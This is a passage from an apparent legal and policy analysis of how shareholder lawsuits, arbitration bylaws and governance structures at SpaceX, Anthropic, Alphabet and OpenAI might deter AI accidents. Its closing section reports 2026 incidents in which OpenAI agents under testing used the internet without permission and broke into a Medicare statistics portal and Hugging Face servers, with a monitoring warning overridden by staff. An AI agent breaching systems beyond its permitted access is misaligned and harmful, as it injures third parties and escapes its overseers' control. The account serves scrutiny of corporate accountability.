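A cash reserve could protect the safety budget in a bad year. Shen and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Cohn and Wardlaw, who found that injuries rise when companies have more debt or suddenly lose cash flow, and fall when companies receive extra cash. The reserve helps only if managers will spend it on training or repairs. If they are saving it for a settlement, they may leave it unspent even as equipment wears out.

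The effect depends largely on how easily a company can build the reserve. Suppose it sets aside $100 million in cash earning 4%, when it could have earned 10% by investing the money in its business. The reserve costs it $6 million a year, which a large and profitable company can afford. A company already short of cash has to find the $100 million first, and maintenance is an easy expense to cut.

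*Why Are Corporate Investment Horizons Shrinking?* gives more reason to worry about crowding out. It examined 18 years of class actions and found that companies moved towards investments with quicker returns after investors sued their competitors. They also paid higher dividends and cut spending on activities that benefit employees, customers and other stakeholders. The researchers' explanation is that managers try to support the share price in the short run because investors usually sue when it falls.

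Spending on safety is vulnerable to that pressure because it costs money now and its main benefit is preventing accidents later. The researchers give the example of an airline that could raise its profits for a while by delaying the replacement of its aircraft. They expected the effect to be weaker at companies with long-term shareholders or a chief executive who focuses on the future, and their data supported this. They did not measure safety spending separately, and most of the class actions probably had nothing to do with accidents. Even so, their results look more like crowding out than a useful reserve, since companies that pay higher dividends have less cash left for anything else.

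## SpaceX's ban on shareholder class actions

The *Silicon Graphics* ruling may have halved securities class actions in the western United States. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has tried to eliminate class actions by its own shareholders. When it listed in June 2026, its bylaws included a class action waiver, which forbids shareholders to sue as a group. Investors supposedly agree to the waiver by buying the shares.

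The ban also protects SpaceX's directors and officers, Elon Musk as controlling shareholder, and the banks that sold the shares. If courts uphold the ban in full, nobody can bring an event-driven class action against SpaceX. Investors can still sue for fraud individually, but few would find it worth the cost.

### Where a shareholder has to sue

Suppose an xAI model causes a serious accident, SpaceX's shares fall, and an investor claims that the company lied about its safety testing. SpaceX's bylaws require her to start in the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024. The same rule covers nearly all disputes between SpaceX and its shareholders, including claims under federal securities law.

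If the Business Court can't hear her claim, it goes to private arbitration in Houston under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. But according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the registration document for its share sale, she can't file for arbitration until a court has declined to send her case to the Business Court in a final judgment with no appeals left. An arbitrator might therefore not look at the facts for years. If courts refuse to enforce the arbitration clause, she goes to federal court in Houston, or to the local state courts if the federal court has no jurisdiction.

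A shareholder has to sue alone, whichever of these places she sues in, and she gives up the right to a jury. She can't combine her claim with other shareholders' claims, although SpaceX can ask to combine them.

SpaceX's arbitration process closely copies federal securities litigation but bars class actions, as Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). Arbitrators must apply the 1995 reform act's strict rules on pleading and discovery and give written reasons, and a court can overturn their award for an error of law. Companies have often distrusted arbitration because it is unpredictable and they can't appeal a bad result. SpaceX has tried to keep the protections companies have in court while removing class actions, which make most shareholder claims affordable.

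Arbitration is also private, and the bylaws require both sides to file any court papers about an award under seal as far as the law allows. The public learned of the gap in BP's safety system when investors found it, but might never learn of a similar gap that an investor found at xAI.

### Why fraud claims end up in arbitration

Under Section 27 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, only federal courts can hear claims under the act, including those under Rule 10b-5. The Texas Business Court is a state court, so it seems unable to hear them. SpaceX argues that shareholders can waive Section 27 and that Texas law gives the Business Court the necessary power, but admits that this argument is untested.

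Manesh thinks the drafters knew that Section 27 would send these claims to arbitration. That benefits SpaceX because the Supreme Court has interpreted the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) as strongly favouring agreements to arbitrate individually. Lawyers widely believe that the FAA overrides the sections of the securities laws that stop investors from signing away their rights. SpaceX may be better off losing its argument about the Business Court, because if it won, fraud claims would stay there and the class action waiver would lose the FAA's support.

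Claims over the offering documents fall under the Securities Act of 1933, which state courts can also enforce, so the Business Court can keep them. The waiver must then be enforceable without relying on the FAA. Section 14 of the 1933 Act voids agreements to waive compliance with the Act, and investors could also argue that the waiver is unfair under ordinary contract law. Consumer Finance Monitor reports very little case law on class action waivers that aren't tied to arbitration. The few courts that have considered them disagree, and there seems to be no controlling Texas appellate ruling.

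| | Fraud claim (1934 Act) | Claim over the offering documents (1933 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Must investors prove intent or recklessness? | Yes | Generally no |
| Where the claim probably ends up | Arbitration | Texas Business Court |
| Legal support for the class ban | The bylaws and the FAA | The bylaws alone |

People who bought shares in the offering may therefore still be able to sue as a class if the registration document hid a safety problem. But that document describes SpaceX as it was in June 2026. If the company misleads investors about a model it releases in 2028, they will probably have only a fraud claim, and the ban is strongest against fraud claims.

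SpaceX also took a risk by choosing Texas arbitration law to govern the proceedings. Texas law lets the parties agree to a full appeal, but the Supreme Court has held that the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) does not. SpaceX needs the FAA to protect its ban on class actions and Texas law to protect its right of appeal, and a federal court might not let it rely on both.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the class ban, and there seem to be no reports of a suit directly testing it. One open question is whether somebody who buys a few shares through a broker has consented to arbitration.

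### How the SEC made the ban possible

A company can't sell shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect, and it normally asks the SEC to speed this up. For decades, the SEC could use that request to keep arbitration clauses out. According to Covington's *The SEC's Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025), its position reflected the view that Section 14 prohibited these clauses. A lawyer writing in Consumer Finance Monitor recalls that about thirty years ago, SEC staff made a savings institution he represented remove such a clause before it could sell shares.

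Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025) reports that the commissioners voted 3–1 on September 17, 2025, to stop objecting to mandatory arbitration clauses. They reasoned that the securities statutes do not override the FAA, so the SEC could not hold an arbitration clause against a company. According to Fenwick's *SEC Weighs in on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*, staff would check only whether the company had disclosed the clause adequately. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Changes Staff's Role in Processing Registration Statements Containing Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* describes the SEC as no longer acting as a gatekeeper. The SEC did not endorse such clauses, and it left the courts to decide whether to enforce them.

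The change was also part of a campaign to "make IPOs great again" by encouraging more companies to list. It can't have encouraged many listings so far. In an October 2026 opinion piece for Chief Investment Officer, *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*, Natalia Renta wrote that more than 330 companies went public in the year after the change and only SpaceX used such a clause.

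### A $53 billion entry requirement for derivative suits

The class ban does not cover derivative suits, but SpaceX limits those to shareholders who own at least 3% of its shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price. That is the highest threshold that Senate Bill 29, a 2025 Texas law, allows companies to set. The law also narrows shareholders' rights to inspect company records, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026).

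Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach 3%, but that would be very difficult. SpaceX raised $75 billion in the offering, and investors who bought shares in it would have to pool about 70% of the shares sold. A pension fund with $500 billion in assets would have to put more than a tenth of its money into SpaceX to qualify on its own. A federal district court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company, though investors could challenge SpaceX's.

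A universal demand law is mild by comparison, because it only makes shareholders ask the board to act before they sue. The funds that sued Boeing's directors relied on about 44,100 internal documents. At SpaceX, they would have had a weaker right to see such documents and almost certainly too few shares to sue.

Texas law also presumes that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. Shareholders who sue them have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. This is probably a smaller obstacle than the 3% threshold, because bad faith is already very hard to prove in Delaware. Other shareholders can't vote the directors out instead, because Musk controls most of the votes.

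### Whether a Delaware company could do the same

Delaware added section 115(c) to its company law in August 2025. Under this section, a company can restrict where shareholders bring claims such as securities fraud but must leave them at least one court in Delaware.

Doru Gavril and Mia Tsui, two lawyers at Freshfields, argue that a Delaware company can still require arbitration. They point out that section 115(c) doesn't contain the word "arbitration". The section also protects people suing "in their capacity as stockholders", which they take to mean people who still own shares when they sue. Manesh answered their argument in *Rebuttal to "Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses"*. According to the legislature's official summary of the change, a company may choose arbitration only if shareholders can still go to court in Delaware. On the Freshfields reading,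 a defrauded investor would also lose the section's protection if she sold her shares the day before suing, although nothing about her claim had changed.

Manesh seems right about what Delaware meant to do. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, apparently agrees, since he called section 115(c) "a giant step backward" and urged the state to amend it. Whether the FAA overrides the Delaware law is less clear. The Supreme Court has struck down state laws that limited private agreements to arbitrate. Manesh replies that arbitration depends on consent, and that a corporate charter needs the consent of the state that grants it, so if Delaware refuses, there is no agreement for the FAA to protect. The argument is clever, but it's hard to be confident that the Supreme Court would accept it.

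A company can also avoid the question by reincorporating in another state. SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in 2024. Zion Oil & Gas, the only other listed company known to have adopted a mandatory arbitration clause after the SEC's change, had also made that move. Manesh thought that if large investors accepted SpaceX's terms, OpenAI and Anthropic might follow. In the fifteen years before SpaceX's clause, shareholders had rejected every arbitration proposal put to a vote by a wide margin, including one at Google in 2012.

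### What it costs to sue alone

Suppose an investor must spend $500,000, mostly on lawyers and an expert on share prices, to take a fraud claim to a decision, and has a 40% chance of winning. The table shows what a small shareholder and a pension fund can each expect to recover if the whole loss counts as damages, and if only 2% of the loss came from the lie, as in the earlier example about price inflation.

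| | Small shareholder | Pension fund |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the shares fell | $5,000 | $50 million |
| Expected recovery if the whole loss counts | $2,000 | $20 million |
| Expected recovery if 2% of the loss counts | $40 | $400,000 |
| Cost of the case | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The small shareholder would lose money even if she were certain to win. SpaceX pays the arbitrators' fees in an ordinary case, but she must pay her own lawyer and expert. If the arbitrators find her claim frivolous, she may also owe SpaceX's legal fees. SpaceX concedes in its registration document that in small cases the extra cost of suing could exceed the recovery. If 100,000 shareholders like her could sue as a class, the same $500,000 in costs would come to $5 each, and their lawyers would normally advance it.

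The pension fund should clearly sue if it can claim its whole loss, but courts have resisted that measure of damages, as BP's earlier buyers discovered. If the lie caused 2% of the fall, the fund can expect to recover $400,000, which is less than the $500,000 cost of the case. It breaks even if the lie caused 2.5% of the fall. But $500,000 is probably too low for a case that may begin with a long fight about which court can hear it. If the case costs $5 million, the fund breaks even only if the lie caused 25% of the fall.

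Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* argues that bringing a claim alone would be prohibitively expensive even for large shareholders. Deminor earns its money by recovering investors' losses, but the arithmetic supports its argument for all but the most serious lies. Some funds would still sue. Large investors are already suing Boeing outside the class action, and they could bring similar individual claims against SpaceX.

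Those investors might also recover a larger percentage of their losses than a class does. Suppose investors lose $10 billion and a class would have settled for 3% of that, or $300 million. If funds with $2 billion of the losses sue separately, they would have to recover 15% for SpaceX to pay as much. They might do so with unusually good evidence, but SpaceX would generally pay less under the ban.

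### Thousands of arbitrations at once

A company that bans class actions can face thousands of individual claims instead. Suppose 10,000 shareholders who lost $5,000 each file for arbitration, and the arbitrators' fees are $20,000 per case. If SpaceX had to pay all the fees, it would owe $200 million before defending any of the claims, so it would be cheaper to pay the shareholders the full $50 million they lost. Lawyers told Law360 in July that SpaceX could face an impractical number of arbitrations.

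SpaceX's bylaws also limit shareholders' ability to bring many similar claims at once. If more than three claims arise from similar conduct within three years, only the first goes ahead. The others wait until it ends, and then those shareholders have to negotiate with SpaceX. If they can't agree, they can resume their cases no sooner than 90 days after the first one ended. Each shareholder also has to pay half the arbitration fees and gets that money back only by winning on every claim. For example, a shareholder might have to risk $10,000 in fees to pursue $5,000. If courts enforce these terms, small shareholders can't put much pressure on SpaceX by filing together.

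The ban also has a drawback for SpaceX. A class settlement ends the claims of nearly everyone in the class, whereas an arbitration award binds only the investor who brought the case. If the first investor wins, the other large funds learn roughly what their claims are worth. SpaceX could then spend years fighting them one at a time, with no way to settle with everyone at once. Only the few investors with losses large enough to justify a case pose this threat.

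### Whether investors lose anything worth having

SpaceX had a reason to want fewer lawsuits. According to The D&O Diary, claims over offering documents are among the most expensive that directors' and officers' insurers face, and they often survive a motion to dismiss because investors don't have to prove intent. Defenders of the ban can also argue that class settlements are circular, because shareholders largely fund their own compensation. They can add that SpaceX disclosed its terms, so investors who disliked them could pay less or not buy.

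That argument is weaker for index funds, which have to buy the shares once SpaceX joins an index they follow. An investor coalition quoted in IR Impact's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance ahead of blockbuster $1.75 trn IPO* (2026) was particularly worried that the shares would soon reach index funds and ordinary savers. Few savers are likely to have estimated the value of a clause deep in a prospectus several hundred pages long.

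Before the listing, public pension funds wrote to SpaceX objecting that mandatory arbitration "shields the company from the deterrents of sound judicial review", as quoted by Fortune (2026). They said they knew of no major American company that had gone public on such terms. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* notes that class settlements returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, while SEC enforcement recovered $345 million. Labaton represents investors in these suits, and circularity reduces the value of the $3.7 billion as compensation. But the comparison suggests that the SEC would have to do far more to replace the threat of private suits.

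Musk, who runs SpaceX, would have borne the cost of a class action unusually directly. He beneficially owned close to half of the shares after the offering, although some of them depend on targets he has not met. If he owned half outright, he would bear about $500 million of an uninsured $1 billion settlement.

But Musk would also bear half of the fall in the share price. If an accident cut SpaceX's value by $100 billion, he would lose $50 billion with or without a lawsuit, and the settlement would add only 1% to that. The ban therefore probably removes little of his financial reason to prevent an accident that investors would notice.

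The ban also leaves the other consequences of an accident in place. Regulators can still fine SpaceX, the SEC can still sue it for fraud, and the bylaws don't bind injured people who own no shares. Large funds can still bring fraud claims alone, and buyers in the offering may get a class action if the ban fails for 1933 Act claims. But small shareholders' fraud claims are practically worthless if the ban holds, and a derivative suit over the board's failure to monitor safety is close to impossible.

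Above all, the ban weakens the incentive to tell the truth about safety. Other companies could easily avoid event-driven suits by staying silent, but SpaceX now has less need to do so. It could publish detailed promises about how xAI tests its models with less fear of a class action by investors, even if the promises were false.

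## Anthropic and Alphabet

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, unlike SpaceX, which moved to Texas. Delaware law requires it to let shareholders sue in at least one court in the state, so SpaceX's arbitration clause would have been hard to copy. There seem to be no reports that Anthropic banned class actions. If it did not, investors could bring the same kinds of suit after an accident involving its Claude models as were brought after the accidents at BP, Massey and Boeing.

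The sums could be far larger at Anthropic. The company sold shares at $83 each and kept about $117 billion after fees, including money from a private sale to seven technology companies (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). It put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into a public benefit fund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), which implies a total value of roughly $1.4 trillion at the offer price. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

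### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
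| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can choose all three. The trust elects three more. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but that the board's nominating committee has to consent and the founders will probably control it. Anthropic warns that holders of the public's shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The founders lose their special share after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no end date.

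Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes Anthropic's trust as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect them, but this trust has no such beneficiaries, so its founding agreement has to specify who may go to court.

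Anthropic, the trustees and the holder of the founders' share can enforce that agreement. Outside shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no votes, so they presumably don't count toward the 10%. On the rough valuation above, a 10% stake in the shares that do count would cost about $90 billion, more than the $53 billion needed for a derivative suit at SpaceX. Anyone who bought in the offering would also have to wait until November 2027 before suing.

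### What a public benefit corporation owes its shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue over that balance. The directors do not owe accident victims or other outsiders a duty merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit.

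Those shareholders must together own 2% of the company or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily hold. Winning would be much harder, because directors satisfy the duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that read a worrying safety report, discussed it and released the model anyway would probably meet that test.

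The remedy is weak too, because a shareholder might win a court order but probably no money. Like Massey, nearly all large Delaware companies use their charters to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. Since 2022 they have been able to protect senior officers as well, though not in derivative suits. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith, so the directors' protection would still apply.

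| Type of claim | Stake a shareholder needs | Usual result of winning |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to investors (Rule 10b-5) | Any shares bought at an inflated price | Payment to investors |
| Error in the offering document (section 11) | Any shares traceable to the offering | Payment to investors |
| Oversight claim against directors | Any shares held since the alleged failure | Payment to the company, or governance changes |
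| Failure to balance public benefit and profit | 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less | Court order |
| Breach of the trust agreement | 10% of the relevant votes for a year | Court order |

An oversight claim would be harder to bring against Anthropic than it was against Boeing. Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety when its 737 MAX crashed, whereas Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Shareholders would therefore have to show that the directors ignored clear warnings. They would also have less evidence, because Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection rights in 2025, mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. They usually could not get the kind of internal emails that helped Boeing's shareholders.

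Delaware law also lets companies reimburse directors' legal expenses and buy insurance for directors. A company generally can't reimburse what a director pays to settle a derivative suit, because that money goes to the company, which would just be giving it back. An insurer therefore usually pays, as at Boeing.

### Section 11 and honest mistakes

People who bought Anthropic's shares in the offering have a stronger claim. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue if the registration statement contained an important error or omission when it took effect. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and most don't have to show that they read the document. In 1983 the Supreme Court called a company's liability under this section "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements".

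If a company wrote in its registration statement that it tested every model for a certain dangerous ability, but a team had skipped the test for one model without telling anyone, investors suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to show that whoever made the statement knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. Under section 11, they would have to show only that the statement was false and that it mattered to investors.

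The rule on damages also favours them. Suppose an accident takes Anthropic's shares from $83 to $50, and the buyers in the offering sue over an error in the registration statement. Their claim would start at $33 a share. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in the main offering, so if the original buyers still held them all, the claim would come to $32 billion. Anthropic could reduce it by proving that something other than the error caused the fall. If it proved that the accident itself caused 98% of the fall, it would owe about $650 million.

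BP's earlier buyers lost their class action largely because they couldn't separate the losses caused by the misstatement from those caused by the spill. Under section 11, the company has to separate them, and it must pay for any losses it can't show were caused by something other than the misstatement.

However, a buyer who paid $120 in the market can recover at most $33 under section 11, because damages are measured from the offer price. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that buyers must also show that their particular shares came from the offering. This becomes very difficult once early investors sell their own shares into the same market, because brokers do not track individual shares. Suppliers that bought in the private sale have no section 11 claim for those shares. All these claims expire no later than three years after the offering.

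Section 11 has one advantage over the other rules as an incentive for safety, which is that it protects people who investigate. Directors, the executives who signed the registration statement and the banks that sold the shares are liable along with the company. Unlike the company, they have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the statement said. Equifax's chief executive, by contrast, became easier to sue because he had commissioned a review of the company's security. A bank selling Anthropic's shares had a reason to ask for the test results, since asking would help to protect it.

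The bankers' review before an IPO is probably the best chance for outsiders to question an AI developer's safety claims. But it happens only once, and the bankers only need the company's description to be accurate. They could confirm that Anthropic had accurately described a weak test without asking it to design a stronger one.

### More than 90 pages of warnings

Anthropic spent more than 90 pages of its registration statement on risks, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Such warnings make it hard for investors to claim later that the company hid the danger. In the CrowdStrike case, similar warnings helped defeat challenges to several of CrowdStrike's statements.

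Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors learned less from the filing than they should have, but it isn't obvious that they could sue. Anthropic's executives have talked publicly about catastrophic risk for years, and a court would assume that investors had heard them.

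Judges generally want warnings to be specific, so a broad one about humanity's survival might count for little in a suit over a model that helped criminals shut down a hospital. The 1995 reform act protects forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. For those, Anthropic would have to rely on a similar rule that judges developed. Neither rule excuses a false statement about the present, and a warning that something "could" happen may itself mislead investors if it already has.

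The statements about Anthropic's safety practices therefore matter more than the warnings. Sharma describes several such statements, some of which investors could prove false more easily than others.

Anthropic states that before each release its Frontier Red Team, a group that looks for dangerous abilities, analyses whether the model could assist cyberattackers. Investors could check that statement against the release records. Anthropic also states that its assessments "may" lead it to delay or withhold a model, which would remain true even if it never did either. A lawyer worried only about liability would therefore prefer to add "may" to the red team statement too.

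The company's separate Responsible Scaling Policy falls between the two. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers already create, both the board and the trust must approve the report. A release without the trust's approval would then seem to be a clear breach, although Anthropic could dispute that it had relied on the argument "heavily".

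None of these suits can deter an existential catastrophe, because investors couldn't collect damages if the courts were destroyed. At most, the suits could encourage companies to take more care to avoid smaller accidents that have the same causes.

### Whether the trust can replace pressure from shareholders

Limiting shareholders' power might be good for safety, since the earlier studies of activist hedge funds and of lawsuits against competitors suggest that investor pressure can push managers towards quick returns. Anthropic's founders can ignore an activist fund, and its directors can put safety ahead of profit without breaching their duty to shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by Ortutay, gives the example of Twitter's directors, who could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation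 would have been freer to refuse.

Unlike shareholders in a derivative suit, the trust can also generally remove the directors it elected without waiting for an accident or proving bad faith. Massey's 2008 settlement left its chief executive, Don Blankenship, in charge of the mines. A trust that controlled most of the board could have pressed to replace him.

But the trustees have to want to act. They have no financial stake in Anthropic's results, so they lose no money from a lawsuit or a fall in the share price. That frees them from commercial pressure, but also means nobody can use money to make them pay attention. They choose their own successors, according to Zinner. Gadinis points out that they can't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like "a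 good governance body, not an AI safety body".

OpenAI offers a discouraging precedent. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). The board had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out. Anthropic's trustees have less direct power than that board had, because they choose directors, not the chief executive.

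The founders do have a financial stake of about 240 million ordinary shares each. The fall from $83 to $50 in the section 11 example would cost each of them about $7.9 billion on paper, and the $650 million settlement would cost each about $9 million if no insurer contributed. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would eventually cut both figures by four fifths but leave them with 50.1% of the votes.

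On the same numbers, a suit would have little effect on a decision to delay a release. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose more testing would stop revenue growing for one quarter, losing about $7.6 billion in sales, and cut the chance of the accident from 3% to 1%. The delay would reduce the expected settlement by only $13 million, but it would reduce the expected fall in the company's value by about $11 billion, which might well justify the delay.

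Anthropic's unusual structure leaves that larger incentive in place. But if the victims are outsiders and the share price barely moves, the trust would be the main internal check. Nobody knows how the trust would behave, because, as Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay, the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller and offer little guidance.

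### Alphabet's other businesses

Alphabet, which owns Google, also develops some of the most advanced AI models. But it earns most of its money from advertising, so a lie about AI safety is harder to detect in its share price.

Suppose two companies each have an AI business worth $1 trillion. The first owns nothing else, and the second has other businesses worth $3 trillion. A false safety claim that adds 1% to the value of the AI business raises the first company's share price by 1% and the second's by 0.25%. Both rises are worth $10 billion, but an expert witness would have much more trouble distinguishing the smaller one from an ordinary day's trading. An accident that cut the value of the AI business by 4% would lower the second company's share price by only 1%, which might be too little for any lawyers to bring a case.

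But if a serious accident halved the value of the AI business, the second company would lose $500 billion. That would be more than enough to attract a suit, and the company's other businesses would help it pay. A diversified developer is therefore less exposed to suits over small and medium failures but better able to pay damages after a huge one. It may also have more to lose, because customers frightened by its AI might stop trusting its other products.

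Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic complicates the comparison a little. If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $50, the stake would lose about $75 billion. Alphabet's investors could sue over that loss only if Alphabet itself had misled them, so most would bear it.

In November 2026, Alphabet shareholders brought a derivative suit against the company's board in a federal court in California, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. They accused the board of ignoring warnings that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints. They say this led to a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data.

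The suit concerns alleged lawbreaking, which usually supports an oversight claim better than a risky business decision does. But the law on training AI with copyrighted work is unsettled, so Alphabet's directors can say they reasonably believed the training was legal, whereas Massey's directors knew of thousands of safety citations. The many pending lawsuits show that others disagree about the law, but a judge may see them as no more than the "yellow flags" in Boeing's second case.

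A ruling for the shareholders could matter for safety, although the suit has little to do with accidents. It would suggest that directors have to monitor how their company builds its models, at least where the law sets limits. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Directors who knew that their company was ignoring its framework would have a weaker defense than Alphabet's directors have over copyright, because they couldn't argue that the law was unclear.

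In 2025 Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on legal compliance to settle a shareholder derivative suit over antitrust violations. Boeing's settlement, by contrast, required no particular amount of spending on safety. Alphabet's commitment averages $50 million a year, which is small for the company, and it covers legal compliance generally, but shareholders could ask for the same kind of commitment after an AI accident.

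### Suits over what AI can't do

Investors who sue over AI have typically accused companies of "AI washing", which means exaggerating what their AI can do or how much money it makes. Cornerstone Research counted seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025, all before SpaceX and Anthropic listed. These 34 cases are a small share of the total, since investors file more than 200 securities class actions each year.

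These suits give companies a reason to describe their products modestly. They do not penalise companies for dangerous models, and a company accused of overstating its AI's abilities might even respond by rushing out a more capable model.

Suits over safety are much rarer, and the clearest examples involve cars. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Investors sued General Motors, claiming it had misled them about the technology's safety. Another group sued Tesla in 2023 over the accident risks of its driver-assistance software, and a federal judge dismissed that case in 2024.

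Some cases fit both categories. Evolv's investors sued over claims about how well its AI scanners detected weapons at the entrances of schools and stadiums. An exaggerated claim about a safety product is also a safety failure if someone gets a knife past the scanner. Similarly, a developer that overstates how reliably its model refuses dangerous requests has both exaggerated its AI and hidden a risk.

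Carmakers have a federal safety regulator that investigates crashes and can order recalls, so on Strauss's evidence the car cases may be easier to bring than a suit over a general-purpose model. No court appears to have ruled yet on a securities class action over an accident caused by such a model.

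## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents as a test

OpenAI had two accidents in the summer of 2026 that resemble the kind of case no court has yet decided. During training and testing, some of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into computer systems at an Australian government agency and another AI company. Enough is now public about both break-ins to estimate what shareholders could have won by suing and to judge whether the threat of a lawsuit would have made OpenAI more careful.

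Investors could not have brought the usual class action, because OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange. On June 8 the company filed confidential paperwork for a listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026, saying safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment to go public", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). The earliest date is now 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

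Rule 10b-5 covers private sales of shares. In mid-September OpenAI was considering a private sale that could value it at $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). The public did not yet know about the Australian break-in. An investor who asked about safety incidents and got a false answer could sue, but would have to prove that he relied on the answer, because the fraud-on-the-market presumption of reliance doesn't apply without a market price.

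### From the break-ins to the apology

Most of these dates come from Australian parliamentary papers, which Information Age summarised in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and from OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in, which Sabin described in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
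| June 19 | An agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool warns of suspicious activity by agents, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models caused the Hugging Face breach |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare breach |
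| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report on the Hugging Face breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare |
| About September 23 | The Medicare breach becomes public |
| September 28 | OpenAI apologises to Australia |

The July break-in was the more serious incident. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face reported a breach the week before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Nonprofit groups later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI did not discover the break-in until days after it happened (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition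 Law*).

The Medicare breach apparently did less harm but took much longer to come out. While researching medical spending, the agent retrieved some non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The company took up to 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to report it, in an email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Australia's prime minister said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

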